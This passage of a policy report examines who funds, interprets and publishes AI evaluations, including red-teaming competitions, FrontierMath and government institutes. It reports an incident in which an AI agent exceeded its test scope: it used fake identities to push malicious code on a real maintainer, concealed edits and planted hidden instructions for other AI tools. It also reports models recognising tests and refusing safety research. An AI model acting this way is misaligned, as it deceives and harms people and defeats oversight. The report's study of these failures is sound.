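Developers had some control over what the public learned. Gray Swan kept seven of the 22 models anonymous in its first results at their developers' request. All seven ranked between ninth and eighteenth. The paper lists Google DeepMind and Amazon among the developers whose models took part, but neither has a named model in those results, so each must have had at least one of the seven. The reason may be innocent, since some of the models were not yet on sale, and the paper later gave results for several named Gemini models in follow-up tests. But readers could not compare Google DeepMind with its rivals from the first table alone.

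The sponsoring developers also received the full set of attacks, including those that worked on other companies' models. The attacks are useful for building defences, but they also gave sponsors a valuable record of their competitors' weaknesses.

The organisers changed this in a smaller follow-up competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says that each participating developer would receive the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, while AISI and CAISI would receive everything. The public got the test software and 95 attacks that had not worked on any closed model. This arrangement seems better because the governments can compare all the models and no company receives the attacks that worked on a rival's closed models.

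Developers had more influence over the design this time. Gray Swan developed the 41 scenarios with AISI and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. CAISI, the American institute, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it helped with the methods of analysis. Of the paper's 31 authors, 17 worked for Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, five for the two institutes and nine for Gray Swan.

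The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper does not name Google among the companies that helped design the scenarios, and knowing the scenarios might have helped those companies a little. But a real difference between the models seems the likelier explanation for the gap, because outside participants wrote the attacks and Anthropic had also done best in the first competition, when Gray Swan and AISI chose the scenarios.

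Gray Swan has continued to raise money from developers. In October 2026, it announced in its *Latest News* that it and leading AI labs were offering $300,000 in a new challenge.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors. It has more than $10 million, and one of its aims is to enable standardised third-party evaluations. No government body helps to run it. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the donors but not how much each gave.

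The fund initially had an intermediary between the companies and the researchers. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the Meridian Institute, a non-profit organisation, as the fund's independent administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has managed the fund directly since then.

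The Forum announced a second group of grants that December, chosen from more than 100 proposals through what Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* calls a rigorous review. A researcher who wants another grant now has to apply to a body that represents the companies whose models the research may criticise. There is no evidence that the companies interfered, and the change was made because Meridian closed, not out of a wish for control. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks, which will require a judgement about which bottlenecks are urgent.

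### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. No government took part, but the case shows how contract terms can keep a developer's funding undisclosed. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, announced the test in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding.

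Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3, a model that set a record on the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that most contributors had expected their work to stay private and be used only by Epoch. Epoch's agreement would have let it tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

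Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing as a held-out set.

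In a comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch cited a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the benchmark's problems. Training on them would have made OpenAI's scores worthless. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders cannot check a verbal promise, and other developers had no access to the problems.

The held-out set was meant to provide a check, but OpenAI would still see the questions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that the public needed to know how the model did on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. His objection is a good one, because OpenAI could easily afford to have experts solve the held-out problems if it wanted the answers. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Even at two days each, 50 problems would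 need only 100 days of expert work.

The held-out set is also small, so it could reveal blatant cheating but could easily miss a modest advantage. Suppose a model scored 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 15% on the 50 held-out problems. The standard error of that ten-point gap would be √(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.15 × 0.85/50), or about 5.7 points. The gap would be suspicious, but it would be less than twice its standard error, so chance could still explain it.

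FrontierMath also contained errors, which led Epoch to correct 135 problems and remove 12 in June 2026, together 42% of the set (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Restricted access may have delayed finding the errors, because few outsiders could check the problems. But OpenAI's money probably helped to fix them, since Epoch lists an audit of FrontierMath's data among its paid work for the company in 2026. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the test.

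| Programme | Who paid | Who wrote the tasks | Who saw the answers or attacks | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Governments, developers, philanthropists and investors | Grant applicants, with advice from AISI | No shared test | Researchers, with any limits set case by case |
| Competition of 2025 | AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others | Gray Swan and AISI | Sponsoring developers received all attacks | Gray Swan and AISI, with seven models anonymous at first |
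| Follow-up competition | AISI and developers | Gray Swan, AISI and developers | Institutes received all attacks, and developers those on their own and open-weight models | Gray Swan, the institutes and developers jointly |
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and philanthropists | Researchers with grants | No general rule announced | No general rule announced |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI | Mathematicians working with Epoch | OpenAI, except for 50 solutions | Epoch for scores, but OpenAI controlled the sharing of problems |

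### What private evaluators accept

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment in October 2026, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. It does accept free model access and computing credits. A developer therefore has no fee to withhold, though it can stop providing access.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including model evaluations. When Epoch considers a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and it prefers work that it can release. Since the FrontierMath affair, it has also promised to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

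Epoch relies mainly on donations, including $22.7 million received from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. This funding should make it easier for Epoch to turn down a bad contract. Epoch discloses the size of most large donations but not the value of its contracts with developers, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can see who paid but not how much Epoch would lose if a particular client left. Epoch also holds some AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio.

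Gray Swan is a business that works with developers to secure their models, so it has the most obvious commercial ties of the three. Those ties could bias it towards lenient results. But it also has an incentive to report alarming ones, because they help advertise the protection it sells against the kind of attack its second competition measured.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

There is no experiment on how payment affects AI evaluators, but *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a good one on pollution auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

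The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Other technicians later repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

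Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference also held among auditors who worked under both systems, so it did not come only from honest people taking the new jobs.

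Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The improvement was modest, but notable for a reform that changed only how the auditors worked.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors can become corrupt when the companies they audit choose and pay them. It shows less clearly which part of the reform matters most, because the plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. A developer that paid into a central pool but still chose its tester would copy only part of the reform, possibly the less important part.

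The lesson applies best to private evaluators that developers hire. Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, and developers do not set their fees, so both institutes already have something like the central pool. The Alignment Project and the competitions resemble the Gujarat audits even less, because nobody needed a favourable report from them to stay in business. There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, so it would be a mistake to expect an effect of the same size.

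Measurements are also harder to repeat in AI. A technician can put a second probe in a chimney and compare the two readings. A second team testing a model may get a different score because it wrote better prompts or had a larger budget, even if the first team was honest. The second team could still check the first team's logs and rerun a sample of tasks under the same conditions. This would catch invented or careless results, but not a test that was too easy from the start.

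Random assignment would be even harder for AI evaluations, because only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, while Gujarat had many qualified auditors. The law also required Gujarat's plants to accept an audit, and the regulator could punish or close those that broke pollution limits. Under the present voluntary arrangements, an AI developer that disliked the tester it was assigned could refuse to hand over the model.

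## Interpretation: who decides what a result means

AISI and CAISI report what a model did in a test and how reliable the measurement is. The developer then decides whether the result means the model is too dangerous to release, using a standard it wrote itself.

### From a score to a judgement

In the fictional cyber test, the model stole the customer database in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate under those conditions could plausibly be between about 3% and 56%. Whether to release the model also depends on assumptions that the test can't supply, so even a precise rate would not settle the decision.

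The developer needs a threshold, the level of ability at which it has promised to act. Suppose the threshold is breaking into a well-defended company without expert help. The mock network had no defenders, so the test does not show that the model has crossed the threshold, and a developer in a hurry could take no further action. A more careful developer might set a lower early-warning threshold, so that success against an undefended network would prompt it to prepare stronger safeguards.

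Whoever interprets the result must also allow for imperfect elicitation, meaning that the tests may not have shown everything the model can do. The testers had perhaps two weeks with the model, while criminals will have months. Raising the compute budget tenfold increased the success rate from zero to 20%, and another tenfold increase could well raise it further. But there is no agreed way to decide how large the allowance should be.

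The verdict also depends on the assumed attacker. An experienced gang can already break into companies, so the model mainly saves it time, whereas an untrained teenager would gain a new ability. But the gang could also get the model past steps where it failed. A test in which the model works alone doesn't directly measure either case.

The risk estimate also depends on how much credit the safeguards get. If each attempt independently has a 95% chance of being stopped by filters, the chance of success per attempt falls from 20% to 1%. Ten attempts would then succeed at least once about 10% of the time, and a hundred attempts about 63% of the time, unless the developer banned the account first. But if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, the filters stop nothing, and the chance over ten attempts goes back up to 89%. Two people who accept every number in the test could therefore put the risk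 over ten attempts at 10% or 89%, depending on whether they assume the attacker has a universal jailbreak.

### What the institutes conclude and leave open

The institutes usually don't say whether their results mean a model is safe or fit for release. In their joint reports of 2024, they warned readers not to interpret the results that way.

AISI's later wording is just as guarded. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It reports "no confirmed instances" of sabotage, which leaves room for cases the researchers missed or could not classify. Even a test with no sabotage at all would not show that a model never does it. A model that sabotaged 1% of its tasks would still have about a one in 20 chance of completing 300 tasks without an incident.

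The team also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research. A refusal is open, so it isn't sabotage, but a company relying on the model still doesn't get the work done, and AISI leaves readers to decide how much that matters.

Alignment test results call for more caution than hacking scores. As UK AISI explains, a capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test has to establish whether it would misbehave if it had the chance. A model that behaves well in a test might still misbehave outside it, especially if it noticed that it was being tested.

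UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and hopes to help establish practices that could later become formal standards. An alarming result therefore has no automatic consequence unless the developer has promised one.

### How developers turn findings into release decisions

Those promises are in the developers' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each describes dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model with those capabilities would need.

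Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but applied the protections because it could no longer rule the possibility out, as it had for every earlier model. In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar choice about ChatGPT Agent, treating it as having "high" biological capability while saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

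Both companies responded to the uncertainty with caution, which seems right. The institutes helped test both companies' safeguards, but each company decided for itself whether its model needed the stronger protections and whether those protections were good enough.

The timing of tests can limit what a framework achieves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes tests tied to its scaling policy, and the company had also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting the model work more widely as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The institute argues that tests before release are still necessary, but control should depend more on gradual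 deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Such updates can be justified, since a threshold written for 2024 models may be too vague to apply two years later. Still, a company is in an awkward position when it rewrites a threshold that its models are approaching.

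An outside reviewer may also disagree with a developer about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR examined the research-automation part of the report with access to a private version and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold by then. METR can publish that opinion, but it cannot make Anthropic act on it.

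Under Executive Order 14409, a model that crosses the US government's threshold for hacking ability becomes eligible for the voluntary review, but the order does not classify it as too dangerous to release.

### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They traced the traffic to an agent running Claude Mythos 5. The agent was supposed to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, but it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

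UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, describes how the agent researched the people who maintained the program and created several fake identities to press one of them into approving the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

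AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Its review found 19 unauthorised actions, in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

That looks like a large difference between the models, but the runs were not independent. If they had been, and both models had been equally prone to act this way, Sol would have had so few of the ten bad runs only about 2% of the time. Instead, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs are therefore better evidence that Mythos 5 could behave like this than of how often it would.

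AISI's own choices also needed explaining. It had given the agents open internet access, switched off the cyber classifiers, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the task. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

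AISI concluded that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Those choices do not fully explain it, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still targeted real people. AISI added that it had seen only a few events, under very specific conditions, and couldn't say how likely the behaviour was under other conditions.

Both sides now had a stake in how the incident was explained. AISI had run the test, so it would be more comfortable with an explanation that stressed the model's faults, while Anthropic had built the model and could blame the test. Anthropic's first statement, in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), said that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about evaluating capable agents safely. Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving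 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that the model had deliberately been given internet access.

### What AISI's October study found

AISI and Anthropic both published longer analyses on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces a technical study to explain the model's part in the incident. During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the model was honestly mistaken, clearer information should have stopped it.

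Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by changing what the model knew. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's log with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from the edited summary in a simulator with no internet access. Separately, the researchers asked it whether the attack was within scope and would harm anyone.

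After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it was working on the task, it continued in all 25 runs even with all 16 additions, if preparations for an attack are counted as well as attempts.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it continued in three of 25 runs. They rightly stress those three, because an agent that ignores a plain prohibition 12% of the time is dangerous. (With 25 runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.) The other 22 runs matter just as much for explaining the incident. Learning that the victim was real made no visible difference to the model's behavior, but an explicit prohibition usually worked. AISI's original test had not included one.

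Järviniemi and colleagues argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish a task influences what the model concludes about the facts. When they asked the model whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers treated a file called CLAUDE.md as a sign of a simulation. The file holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, and many human programmers keep one. In 12% of its answers, the model said the date, 2026, looked fake. Mythos 5 made more bad arguments of this kind than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability alone is an unlikely explanation.

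The researchers also point out that all the clearly invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the attack go on. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the maintainer was real and so a model could argue otherwise only with bad arguments. A fairer check would include cases where the target was simulated, to see whether the model then made equally bad arguments that it was real.

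To find out how widespread the behaviour was, AISI put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each. It recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
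| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The same score means different things for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would fail. A more capable model deciding on the same basis as GPT-5.5 might therefore attack.

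The other figures are harder to interpret because some models often indicated that the setup might be artificial. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and a model may attack more freely if it treats nothing as real. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the runs where AISI could read that reasoning in full, but the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Those newer models may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

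AISI also depended on Anthropic's technology for these measurements, because it used Opus 5 to run the simulations and to classify what every model did, including Opus 5.

In its system card for Mythos 5, written before the incident, Anthropic describes the model's behaviour in alignment tests as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8". In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. These statements may both be accurate, since the system card's alignment assessment was not designed around this scenario. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, so longer tests might have narrowed the gap. But nobody reading "roughly comparable" would have expected such a large gap in any important setting.

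The system card also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, which means tricking an AI system with hidden instructions. The test covered whether outsiders could mislead the model, but not whether the model would use the same trick on other people, which it did a few weeks later.

### Where AISI and Anthropic differ

AISI and Anthropic agreed on much. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepts AISI's account that the model acted beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, and that this affected real people and organisations.

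Anthropic described the model's conduct more harshly than AISI did. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), while AISI had reported signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours" in August. Anthropic evidently did not use the test conditions to excuse its model.

AISI and Anthropic differed on why newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum describes the disagreement as being over whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. AISI says it cannot confidently credit training, because the newer models were also much better at recognising an alignment test. Anthropic presumably gives training more of the credit. The question matters commercially as well as scientifically, because Anthropic is now selling the newer models.

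The organisations published separate analyses, but they had shared and discussed their findings while working, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two isolated investigations. A few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, and a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed.

AISI and Anthropic had different evidence beyond the transcripts. AISI had the full written reasoning of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it could show that the problem affected both companies' models. But it lacked information about how the companies had trained them. Its main hypothesis is that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, though it acknowledges that the evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic is much better placed to test this hypothesis on Mythos 5, but it also has the most to lose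 from the result.

Earlier incidents make AISI's interpretation more plausible. In September Anthropic analysed four cases in which Claude models had reached the open internet during tests built by an outside partner. The models' behaviour was more excusable in these cases, because the partner had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had left them connected. Even so, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, Anthropic found the same bias towards treating real targets as simulated. Anthropic also found that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions in one of the cases, because the model's reasoning made them look legitimate.

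AISI is giving METR the transcripts of its own incident for an independent review. The review should help show whether AISI has assessed itself fairly, a question neither AISI nor Anthropic is well placed to answer.

### What AISI changed afterwards

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its testing, after making the changes it had promised with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed the tests and their environments. Cyber tests used to have internet access by default, but AISI now has to justify it each time. It also promised extra checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route.

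By August, it had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The changes make AISI's tests safer but will complicate comparisons over time. An agent that can't freely download tools may do worse than one that can, even if the underlying model is just as good. If scores fall after October, readers will need to know how much of the fall is due to the new restrictions.

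### METR's review of Anthropic's reasoning

In another section of its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in its previous report. METR assessed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The review is useful because METR judges Anthropic's conclusion separately from the argument for it.

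METR's best guess was that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

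The reasons for a low risk rating matter because they determine how long the rating will hold. Roughly, the risk is the chance that a model is badly misaligned, times the chance that it could then carry out a catastrophic plan, times the chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. With invented values of 10%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%. If the next model is twenty times as likely to be able to carry out such a plan, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1%. A low rating based on good alignment would therefore be more likely to hold for the next model than one based on limited ability.

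METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, had already made a similar separation in March, assessing the adequacy of the company's information and the rigour of its analysis under separate headings. Readers can't easily judge the two separately from an institute's finding that a model failed a test or a developer's statement that it met a threshold.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they were judging Anthropic's account of its evidence. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR says it made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter its conclusions.

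The dates also limit what readers can conclude about the incident from the review. Anthropic's report covered the risk as of 15 July, and the first unauthorised action in AISI's test took place ten days later.

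## Publication: who releases the results and what is kept back

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but had published full reports on only about five models or model families. For most of the rest, the public doesn't know which model CAISI tested, what it found, or who decided not to publish a report.

### How results reach the public

The two joint reports of 2024, on Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, are still the fullest accounts of American government tests on a partner's model. AISI and CAISI wrote them together. The reports give the number of tasks, the limits on each attempt and the standard errors, which was enough detail to expose the two conflicting scores for o1. The institutes did not say whether the developer read the draft or could ask for changes. Either institute could presumably have delayed publication.

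AISI also publishes its own reports, some of which name its partners' models. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises one from April. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a company, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. The three published British memoranda do not set out what a developer may see or change before such a report appears. AISI is a government body, so ministers could in principle delay a report, though there is no public sign that they have.

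When the findings appear only in a system card, the developer writes the account and decides when to release it, and readers have to trust its summary. The institute may have agreed to the wording, but no published rule gives it a right of approval.

AISI sometimes pools its results instead. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines findings from many models without naming them, so it shows how fast models are getting better at hacking but not which ones to worry about. Pooling probably lets AISI publish some results that it would otherwise have to withhold, because it doesn't make any company look worse than its rivals.

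Many results are never published. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and that Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. NIST lists no report on either model among CAISI's posts.

| Route | Who writes | Who sees the draft | Who could delay it | What a reader can check |
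|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint report | Both institutes | Both institutes; the developer's role is undisclosed | Either institute or its government | Tasks, scores and margins of error |
| Institute's own report | The institute | Undisclosed outside the institute | The institute or its government | Scores for named models and some of the method |
| System card | The developer | The developer; no published right for the institute | The developer | Often only the developer's summary |
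| Pooled findings | The institute | Undisclosed outside the institute | The institute or its government | Trends, but not individual models |
| No publication | Nobody, for the public | Does not apply | Does not apply | Nothing |

A developer could also delay a report published through any of the first four routes if its agreement gave it that right, or if it handed over the model late.

### Chinese models and partners' models

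CAISI has published far more about Chinese models than about its partners' models. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned about censorship. That autumn it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) covers CAISI's May 2026 report. CAISI then reported on GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, bringing the total to at least six reports in about a year. NIST lists no full report on a partner's model since the one on o1 in December 2024.

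The Chinese companies had no agreement with CAISI, but signing one did not keep all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's results private. Both had already signed when CAISI helped write the long reports of 2024, one of which disclosed that known jailbreaks worked on Sonnet. AISI published named results for Mythos Preview even though it depends on the same companies' goodwill. The agreements' terms on publication are not publicly known, so they may still keep some results private, and the renegotiated American agreements may be stricter.

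Most of the Chinese models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run them, so CAISI could test them without permission and publish the results without revealing a company's secrets. Publishing results about unreleased American models is more sensitive, but that doesn't explain why CAISI published so little about American models once they were on sale.

Politics probably accounts for some of the difference. The administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. A report that a Chinese model is behind also suits a government that wants to advertise American leadership. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the Kimi K3 report for this purpose.

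*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) names the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 but refers to the American models only as a group. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. On a test of breaking into the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of attack in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

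Readers can still check the main conclusion. A model that fails 41 times out of 41 could have a true success rate of up to about 7%, far below the leaders' 49%, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Readers can also use AISI's April report to estimate roughly where Kimi K3 stands among American models. If AISI used the same compute budget in both tests, Kimi K3's average of 17 steps was about the same as Opus 4.6's and well below Mythos Preview's. But readers cannot reconstruct the American trend line in the joint report, because they don't know which models are on it.

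CAISI had been more open the previous November, when it named GPT-5 and Opus 4 in its comparison with Kimi K2 Thinking. Both models were already on sale. For the Kimi K3 report, the institutes tested American models with their safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's help. Perhaps the institutes withhold model names when a result depends on special access. But the White House had reportedly intervened in CAISI's publishing between the two reports, which could explain the change just as well.

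### The instruction of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the instruction to a growing fear that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

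The White House did not give this explanation in public. A spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were helping to carry out the president's AI agenda. Some officials also complained that the executive order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, so the pause may have had as much to do with rivalry between offices as with security.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June (*CAISI Letter*, Budd 2026), he accepted that the NSA should help secure critical systems, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on open findings, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

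The halt was partial. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and called it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release (CAISI, 2026). The report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and the one on GLM-5.3 came later. CAISI has also issued guidance, including a draft on measuring how much a model helps its users, which is open for comment until February 2027. In October, the AI company Scale published a test to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

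The Associated Press therefore exaggerated in November when it wrote that the office had stopped publishing its research. The instruction seems to have affected reports on American models, but CAISI had not published a full one for about 18 months, so the instruction may mainly have removed an option that the office was hardly using.

The halt may have affected what CAISI published about Chinese models. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in these models (Khanna, 2026, *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*). He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements and why officials had blocked its model assessments, and he requested answers by 1 September.

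The lack of censorship findings in the Kimi K3 report proves little, because the report covered a quick cyber test and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the institutes could run. If CAISI has dropped the subject altogether, fear of misuse is a poor explanation, because knowing which questions a Chinese model avoids would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

### The unpublished framework

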